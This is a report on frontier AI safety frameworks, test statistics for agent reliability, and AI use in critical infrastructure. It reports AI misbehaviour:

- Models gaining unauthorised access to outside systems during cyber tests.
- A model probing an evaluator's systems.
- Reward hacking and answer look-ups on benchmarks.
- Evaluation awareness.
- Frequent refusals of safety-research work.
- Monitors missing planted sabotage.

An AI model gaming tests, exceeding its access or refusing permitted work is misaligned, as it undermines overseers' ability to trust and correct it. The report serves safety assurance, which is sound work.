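- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Neither case covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, although a pause would be hardest and perhaps most needed then. Anthropic can still pause in other cases, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

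Anthropic's main justification is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. Its announcement also says that one company may be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but every developer can make it about the others, and none will pause if they all do.

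Either of two developments would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

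On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based the later statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" the doubling.

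The expectation matters because benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind them is over. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to Zinner, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. With a figure so close to the threshold, small choices about how to measure progress could determine whether it counts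 as crossed.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. At this stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, systematically test its models' alignment, and become better than its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It must also publish its findings and have an outsider review them. The company said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

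OpenAI reached its own highest rating in the same period. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later and confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

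OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring among the safeguards for Astra. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards are meant to stop malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. They may also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. The rating has therefore at least changed the product, at a commercial cost to OpenAI.

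### Should companies write their own levels?

Critics who say companies change their safety commitments when it suits them can point to good examples from Anthropic. In May 2025, the same month it first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. It has also rewritten its threshold for automated research more than once since February 2026.

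Each change had a plausible reason. Anthropic argued that stolen weights mattered less than jailbreaks for the misuse it was worried about, and that the three-month interval forced its teams to rush. In July it revised the research threshold to clarify that AI merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes would not count, which made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic still declared four months later that it had met the threshold, and OpenAI gave Astra a rating that brought extra costs and scrutiny, so neither company has used its power over the definitions simply to avoid bad news. But an outsider can't easily tell a justified revision from a convenient one, particularly when the evidence is secret.

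The argument for letting companies set the requirements is that they know how they trained a model, how their staff use it and what the unreleased versions can do. METR could estimate the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company shared private data. A government that set a detailed list of controls in 2023 would have chosen some of the wrong ones, as Anthropic found it had done in its own lists.

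Developers know their systems best, which is a good reason for them to write the safety case but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the manufacturer analyses its aircraft and produces the evidence, while the regulator sets the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. This arrangement can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft best. They rated an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight-control software as less than catastrophic because they assumed pilots would quickly correct it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

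A sensible division of work would let frontier developers propose the tests and write the safety argument, while a body with no stake in the launch sets the acceptable risk and approves any change to it. Anthropic favours a similar arrangement, writing that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and which arguments are adequate. The independent body would need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and would need staff who could tell when a test had become too easy.

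## How much testing would show that a model meets a high safety level?

The most direct evidence that an agent rarely fails is a long run of tests without a failure. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed, and engineers have used it for decades to decide what testing can prove about software.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose an agent fails in some dangerous way in a fraction *p* of its tasks. It gets through one task safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse needs a clean run so long that an agent this bad would be unlikely to produce it. For a confidence level *C*, such as 95%, the requirement is

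(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

and taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the tester needs roughly 3/*p* trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
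|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Here, 95% confidence means that an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that an agent is safe once it has passed need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the agent seemed to be safe before testing.

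A developer could run 30,000 tasks, but having a person check each one for ten minutes would take 5,000 hours. Automatic graders are cheaper, but a grader that misses half the failures doubles the number of tasks needed. The agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would complete the run without a failure only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

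About 47,000 trials with one failure support the same claim as 30,000 with none. But the tester has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

The same arithmetic applies to the safety case in the last section, where monitors and reviewers missed 3 of 60 planted acts of sabotage. With so few trials, their true miss rate could be as high as 12%. Catching all 60 would have shown only that they miss fewer than 5%. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, the company would have to plant about 300 acts and catch them all.

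Whether a dangerous failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks is good enough depends on how many tasks the agent does. At a million tasks a day, it would mean 100 dangerous failures a day. Older industries require much lower failure rates when lives are at stake. The least strict limit within the highest safety integrity level is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing that a system meets it would take about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years.

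Unlike an aircraft, a model can run as many copies at once. A million copies would complete 300 million hours of testing in less than two weeks, so time is a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for earlier software. Cost is still an obstacle, since the test would cost $3 billion at $10 an hour. Another is finding enough test situations that differ in ways that matter.

### The classic papers and the replies to them

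Two papers from 1993 established this limit for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered whether engineers could avoid the enormous testing times. One way was to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. Another was to run several independently written programs and take the majority result. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, they should fail together only once in 100 million hours.

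Butler and Finelli objected that showing the failures to be unrelated would require testing for as long as before. There was already evidence that they are related. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

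Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system runs for a time *t* without failure. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the system runs for a further time *t* without failure is only 50%. A year without failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of another, which falls far short of showing that the system would run for 10,000 years. Anyone confident of such a low failure rate must have got most of that confidence from something other than the test.

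Later work tried to make proper use of that other evidence. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo combined clean tests with a prior probability that the program has no relevant fault at all. Call that probability π, and suppose that if the program does have a fault, it fails at some unknown rate *q*. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is

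(1 − π) *q* (1 − *q*)ⁿ / [π + (1 − π)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

After *n* clean trials, the chance of failure on the next one is highest if *q* is about 1/*n*. If *q* were much larger, the tests would probably have exposed the fault, and if it were much smaller, the next trial would probably go well. With π at 90% and 30,000 clean trials, the chance of failure on the next trial is at most about 1 in 760,000, whatever *q* is. An observer with no prior opinion would have put it at 1 in 30,000.

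The 90% figure is hard to justify for a frontier model. For a short program, engineers can cite a precise specification, a mathematical proof and a good record with similar programs. A frontier model has no full specification, and after the jailbreaks and escapes of 2026 nobody could seriously give one a 90% chance of having no dangerous fault.

The method is more useful for the simple parts around a model. In the invoice example, the payment system enforces the $10,000 monthly cap in a few lines of code that the agent can't change. Engineers can reasonably be 90% sure that those lines are right. The cap then provides the assurance against large losses, so the agent only has to be good enough to be worth using. Where no simple limit can separate safe from harmful actions, as with an agent that writes software, developers usually add a second AI system as a monitor. Knight and Leveson's result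 is a reason not to multiply the agent's and monitor's failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together.

### Three assumptions that agents break

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the tasks the agent will meet in use, and that the agent does not change between trials.

**Independence** fails because testers usually run a limited number of scenarios many times. If they run each scenario *m* times, and results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is

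*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenarios with 100 runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario, ρ, is 0.5. The effective number of independent trials is then about 600, and the upper bound on the failure rate weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. If the model passes every trial, ρ can't be estimated from the results, because there are no failures to compare.

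Real failures do cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and a fourth was later found in transcripts the scan had missed. All four came from tests built by the same partner. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. By contrast, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a single UK AISI challenge, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate of serious failures could therefore be about one in 100 million or one in five, depending on which transcripts are counted. An average over a broad set of tests mostly reflects how many of the risky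 situations its designers included.

The formula assumes **an unchanged model**. AI developers replace models every few months and change their instructions, tools and safeguards in between, so the assumption is less reasonable for them than for a valve or a flight computer. Strictly, each change sets the count of clean trials back to zero. A developer may argue that a small change leaves the old results valid, but that is an engineering judgement the formula doesn't support. Even the same weights can behave differently. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network of government testing institutes, warns that companies hosting a model may compress it or reduce how much text it can take in, which can materially change its abilities.

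**Realistic tasks** are the hardest to provide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* points out that small differences in wording can produce large differences in test scores, so a result from one set of prompts may not hold for another. Attackers will also search for a hidden instruction that defeats the agent and, if they find one, use it every time. The average failure rate on ordinary tasks doesn't show how long that search would take.

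### When the model suspects a test

Tests are also less realistic when a model suspects it is being evaluated. On 2 December 2026 the British institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its testing of models before release. In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

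One severe way to allow for this is to discard every clean trial in which the model had the thought. That would leave 1,200 of 30,000 trials and weaken the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. Restoring the original bound would take 750,000 trials in total.

This reading is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may decide that it is and act no differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the narrower measure that Anthropic used in its own audit. A judge looked at readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal states for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts. Discarding 43% of 30,000 trials leaves 17,100, which gives a bound of about 1 in 5,700. Cheema objects that Anthropic reported little about the direction or size of the effect,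 so readers can't tell how far to discount its results.

The effect does not always make a model look better, either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the British incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting simulated. A tester who follows this advice would discount the trials in which the model behaved well but keep all the failures.

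The 1 in 400 figure could also be too optimistic. Discarding trials works only if the tester can tell which ones to discard, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. NAAIMES treats measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, expects awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it. The 1,200 remaining trials may also be unrepresentative, if the model was least suspicious of the dullest and safest tasks.

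Testers could measure the effect directly by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test. This is practical for common behaviour. If an agent took a forbidden shortcut in 10% of obvious tests and 15% of disguised ones, about 700 runs of each kind would probably reveal the difference. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, the comparison would need tens of thousands of runs that the model did not recognise as tests. A developer who could produce those runs would already have solved the problem of models recognising tests.

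### Weak attempts to find a model's limits

Many safety arguments rest on what a model cannot do. The formula applies to these too if each failed attempt at the dangerous task is counted as a clean trial. But the attempts count only if the testers brought out the model's real ability, a process researchers call elicitation. They can reword the instructions, add software tools, allow more attempts, train the model further on similar tasks or remove its safeguards. A determined attacker could do the same and might have months to do it. In the invented safety case, the outsiders raised the agent's score from 11 tasks to 34 without changing the model.

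Elicitation can also exaggerate ability. If testers adjust their prompts until a model solves a particular set of problems, then report its score on the same set, the score partly reflects the adjustment. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final measurement.

This precaution uses up much of the sample. If testers set aside 75 of 100 tasks for tuning, 25 remain for the final set. If the model fails all 25, its success rate is below about 11% at 95% confidence. An attacker with 20 independent tries could still have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that to 10%, the testers would need more than 500 failed attempts in the final set.

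Refusals reduce the number of usable trials in tests of behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but two of the models frequently refused to do the work. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so a refusal doesn't count as a clean trial. If a model refused 40% of 30,000 tasks, the remaining 18,000 would support a bound of 1 in 6,000.

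### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. NIST explains that rewarding models for success during training can teach them to exploit loopholes in a task. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models exploited bugs in the scoring software to get impossibly high scores. The models could recognise that their users would not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked.

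Some loopholes let a model simply look up the answer. NIST reports that on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one such case for OpenAI's o3. It found none for the other models it checked. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix old bugs in public software, an agent could look up a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

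In a more worrying case, staff had accidentally made a UK AISI cyber evaluation impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. UK AISI warns that its monitor may miss some cheating, so its published rates are lower limits.

A model that cheats on a test of a dangerous skill by copying answers looks more capable than it is. If it cheats on a test of safe behaviour by tampering with the scoring, a failure can be recorded as a pass. No test can establish a failure rate lower than the error rate of its own scoring. If tampering turned a failure into a pass unnoticed in 1 of every 1,000 trials, a record of 30,000 clean trials could include 30 failures. Running more trials would not help, because the number of hidden failures would grow in proportion.

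A model prone to one kind of failure may also be prone to others. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that, across many models, those that cheat more on agent tasks also more often make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The post calls this weak evidence of a general tendency. If the tendency is real, a tester who finds frequent cheating should also trust the agent's reports of its own work less.

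### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance on testing is new and makes modest claims. Before its change of name in 2025, the British institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too new for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft NIST AI 800-2, still describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The comment period for that draft ended on 31 March 2026.

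NAAIMES, which builds on the NIST draft, recommends that evaluators define exactly what they are measuring before they choose a test, and estimate in advance how many test items they need. They should run each item several times and report the uncertainty in the result. They should also keep complete logs and read a sample of them, since an average score can hide misunderstandings, refusals and cheating. Internet access should be off unless the test requires it. The document also describes preregistration as best practice. Researchers would settle their methods before seeing any data, which would prevent a tester from quietly extending a failed run.

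Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. Suppose a model correctly answers the same 90 of 100 questions every time. Repeated runs will put its accuracy on that set at almost exactly 90%, but its accuracy on similar new questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Safety claims nearly always concern new situations, so the relevant measure is accuracy on the wider range of questions.

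NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models for such estimates, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. These models treat the difficulty of each question as a separate source of variation, so that 100 runs of one question aren't counted as 100 different questions. They can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages, but only if the analyst specifies them correctly. They also need some variation in the results, which a test with no failures doesn't provide.

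New test material makes it harder for models to copy answers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform, unveiled in July 2026, grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing part of a test so that outside experts can judge its quality, and hiding the rest so that future models don't get the answers.

Sample size is an even tighter limit in uplift studies, the subject of CAISSI's draft SP 2400-801, which NIST released on 24 November 2026. These studies compare groups of human volunteers, who are much harder to add than automated test runs. If 10% of unaided novices complete a laboratory task, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 20%. If 30 novices try with the model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. A small study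 can therefore reveal a large effect, but it can't support a claim that a model gives hardly any help.

The July NAAIMES guidance covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out most of the tests that a high safety level for agents would depend on, including agent evaluations, uplift studies, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, although it notes that many of its practices also suit agents. The AI Security Institute says the network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance. Until then, a standards committee setting a maximum failure rate for agents would have no agreed international method for testing whether an agent met it.

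## What does critical infrastructure need that a general AI framework does not give?

A water utility can't shut off the water while it investigates an AI mistake, so it has to know in advance what its pumps will do when the AI is wrong or unavailable. NIST's general AI framework leaves the utility to work that out. The framework suits a city's invoice agent partly because the city can recover from most mistakes by suspending the agent, correcting the payments and restarting it.

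### How operational technology differs from office computing

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and railway signals. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares it with ordinary information technology (IT):

| | Office computing | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Keeping data secret and accurate | Human safety, then protecting the process |
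| Delay | Often acceptable | Often unacceptable |
| Restarting | Usually acceptable | May be unacceptable; operators plan outages days or weeks ahead |
| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | Only after the vendor and the operator have tested them |
| Typical lifetime | 3–5 years | 10–15 years, sometimes longer |

How fast a system must respond depends on its job. A protective relay on a high-voltage line has to detect a short circuit and signal a breaker within tens of milliseconds. A large language model takes seconds to write an answer, so it can't do the relay's job however accurate it is. It is fast enough for a pump schedule that changes a few times a day.

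Some ordinary security measures are dangerous in a control room. An office system can lock an account after five wrong passwords, but a plant operator who mistypes during an emergency still needs to reach the controls. NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety.

Infrastructure equipment outlasts AI models by even more than it outlasts office software. A pump controller that a utility installs this year may still be running in 2040, while AI developers replace their models every few months. A model can also become unavailable without notice, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did for 19 days in June 2026.

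Many operators also lack basic protections. Attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports, citing an industry coalition's paper, that much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet and had default passwords or none. CISA warns that attackers' AI agents exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. A utility with these weaknesses would gain more from disconnecting its pump controllers from the internet than from any AI framework.

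### NIST's planned profile

NIST intends to adapt its AI framework to these conditions in a Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile. Sheh and Stanley outlined the plan on 7 April in *Concept Note* (2026). The profile will point operators to risk-management practices, then help them explain their needs to suppliers. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names energy, water and transportation among the sectors.

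The concept note gives eight examples of AI systems, each with features that would make it easier to trust:

- agents that respond to cyberattacks by themselves, within tested guardrails
- plant monitors that withstand manipulated input and watch for conditions outside those they were verified for
- diagnostic assistants whose recommendations engineers can trace and audit
- systems that predict and maintain stability, with verifiable performance guarantees
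- robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers
- digital twins (live simulations of a real site) that keep data centres running in an emergency without overloading local utilities
- optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert their supervisors
- compliance and risk monitors that keep a human in the loop

Sheh and Stanley identify four stringent requirements of the whole sector. AI systems must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and explainable, a characteristic already included in NIST's general framework. They must also degrade gracefully, losing functions gradually instead of all at once, and be fail-safe, ending up in a safe condition when they break. Sheh and Stanley also stress resistance to attack and rigorous testing, and they want the profile to account for old equipment, scattered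 sites and limited resources.

Determinism is an awkward requirement for a language model. Developers usually build some randomness into its answers, but removing it would not achieve much. An operator needs to predict how the system will handle new inputs, and changing one word in a request could still produce a very different plan. The concept note's entry on robots and vehicles is more realistic because it assigns the fail-safe function to a separate deterministic controller.

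The supply chain matters because an operator rarely deals with the company that trained the model. For example, a utility might require its pumps to return to conventional control within a minute of losing contact with the AI. The engineering firm that installs the system would write this into its contract with the software vendor. The vendor would need the model's host to report outages promptly and give notice before it changes the model. If the host refuses, the vendor has to detect those changes itself, and the utility should know this before it signs a contract. The profile is meant to give these companies common terms for such requirements.

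NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and a planned Slack channel, but NIST had not published a draft profile by early December 2026. NIST is also still revising the general framework, so the text that the profile adapts may change.

NIST's separate guide to operational technology (OT) security may not fill the gap. In January, ExecutiveGov reported that NIST was considering adding guidance on AI to the next revision. NIST released the draft in September, with comments open until 30 November. The bulletin announcing it, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists new material on water systems, freight rail, cloud services and other subjects, but does not mention AI.

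### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The most detailed official advice so far is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). CISA wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Its four principles are voluntary.

*Understand AI* describes how AI can go wrong in a plant. A model becomes less accurate as the plant changes, a problem engineers call drift. False alarms distract operators, and staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Language models can produce plausible but false readings, so the agencies conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies advise training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the sound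 of a machine.

*Consider AI use in the OT domain* starts with whether the operator needs AI at all, a step NIST's framework also recommends. In the agencies' fictional example, an operator buying a system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead first sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Under the same principle, operators should find out where AI is embedded in the products they buy, insist that suppliers tell them about faults, and keep the ability to switch AI features off. Where possible, the plant should push data out to the AI so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant's network.

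*Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks* calls for defined roles for senior managers, engineers and security staff, and says AI should go through the operator's existing security audits. Tests should begin on equipment that isn't running the plant. The operator also sets performance and safety thresholds below which the plant goes back to a system without AI. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

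*Embed oversight and failsafe practices* applies once the system is running. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log the AI's decisions under its own identity, and define safe operating bounds. They should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Every AI system also adds new ways for the plant to fail, so operators have to add these to their safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing the AI.

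The guidance is much more specific about plant conditions than NIST's general framework, but it sets no numerical limits, so operators still have to decide how inaccurate a model may become before they switch it off. It also warns that people come to depend on automation, which makes human oversight a weaker safeguard.

### Later guidance on agents, and an older framework

In May 2026, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, including CISA and the NSA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance on AI agents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. People should still approve high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

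The guidance is partly intended for infrastructure operators, but it deals with agents in IT environments and doesn't explain whether scheduling pumps counts as low-risk. An operator could argue that the task is low-risk if something outside the agent's control prevents serious harm, but would have to show this at its own plant. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarises the October 2026 practices for agents that exceed their instructions, but those practices are mainly for developers and evaluators.

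The Department of Homeland Security had earlier tried to divide the work among everyone involved. Its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, from November 2024, was voluntary and addressed five groups:

- cloud and computing providers, who should secure their facilities and watch for suspicious use
- AI developers, who should design models securely and test them for dangerous capabilities
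- infrastructure operators, who should protect their systems, monitor the AI's performance and be open about how they use it
- civil society, including universities, which should contribute research and help develop standards
- governments, which should support good practice, use AI responsibly themselves and work with other countries

An advisory board that included the heads of leading AI companies helped write the framework. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the board, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees. The framework now has little visible role. CISA, which is part of the same department, doesn't list the framework among the resources in its 2025 guidance, and NIST's concept note doesn't mention it either.

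### How existing safety and security standards deal with AI

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, requires engineers to specify what a safety function must do and then show that the system does it. Closing a valve at a certain pressure is easy to specify, but nobody can write a complete specification for an agent based on a frontier model, so engineers can't show that the agent is safe this way.

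Designers can instead avoid relying on the agent for safety. IEC 61508 allows an ordinary control system that meets none of its safety levels, as long as the designers don't assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. They then add separate protection good enough to make up for the assumed failure rate. An agent can serve as the ordinary control system, but its designers would need to assume more frequent failures unless they had evidence for the 11-year figure. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, includes using conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment in this way.

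Chemical plants and refineries often rely on a safety instrumented system for protection. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. According to NIST's 2023 guide, engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the control system so that a failure in one would not disable the other.

This arrangement can greatly reduce the risk of failure. Suppose an agent would overfill a water tank once a year if nothing stopped it, and a separate switch fails to stop the pumps one time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Even if the agent is ten times worse than expected, the tank overflows no more than about once in 100 years. By the rule of three, showing that the agent alone would cause only one overflow in 1,000 years would take about 3,000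 simulated years without an overflow. An engineer can test the switch in a few minutes by lifting its float.

A plant's safety and control systems have to be actually separate. Some modern plants connect the two, which gives operators more information but also gives attackers a possible route between them. In 2017, attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and planted malware known as Triton on its safety controllers. An AI agent that could reach those controllers would pose the same danger.

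The other main industrial standard, the IEC 62443 series, covers security. The International Society of Automation oversees it, according to Mimoso in *Tatyana Bolton on IEC 62443 as a Global OT Security Standard*. Engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between them, known as conduits. They set a target security level for each zone, from 1 (to guard against accidental or casual misuse) to 4 (to guard against attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills). Safety equipment belongs in its own zone.

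This approach suits a component that nobody can fully specify, because engineers mainly need to know what it can reach. They can give the agent its own zone and a single conduit that carries only pump schedules. But the conduit will also carry a bad schedule if it is in the right format, so an attacker who has fooled the agent with planted text doesn't need to break through the boundary. The equipment on the other side must therefore check what the schedule would do.

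A protection system also needs a safe state to move to. A train can usually stop, but operators can't simply switch off a power grid, and disconnecting one overloaded line may overload the next. Stopping a town's water pumps is safe only while there is water in the tank. Such systems need a simpler way to keep operating as their fallback, and staff have to be able to use it. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

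### An agent that schedules pumps

A hypothetical small utility pumps water into a tank that supplies a town. The tank holds 800 cubic metres for each metre of depth and overflows at 5 metres. On a summer afternoon the town uses 300 cubic metres an hour. Electricity costs 12 cents more per kilowatt-hour from noon to 6 p.m., so the utility wants an AI agent to fill the tank in the morning and turn the pumps off in the afternoon.

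Ordinary optimisation software could handle the prices. The utility chooses an agent because it can also read maintenance notes and weather warnings, and it sets the agent up like this:

| | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| **Permitted actions** | Read tank levels, flows, prices, forecasts and maintenance notes; propose pump start and stop times for the next 24 hours; move an approved time by up to 30 minutes |
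| **No access** | Valves, chlorine dosing, the controller's program and all the limits |
| **Fixed limits** | The pump controller stops the pumps at 4.5 m, starts them at 2 m, and never starts two within five minutes, which could cause a damaging pressure surge; a separate float switch cuts the pumps' power at 4.7 m |
| **Fallback state** | The old automatic control, which starts the pumps at 3 m and stops them at 4.2 m, takes over if the agent is silent for an hour or an operator presses a button |
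| **Human role** | An operator approves each day's schedule and any larger change, resets the float switch after checking the tank, and regularly practises running the pumps by hand |

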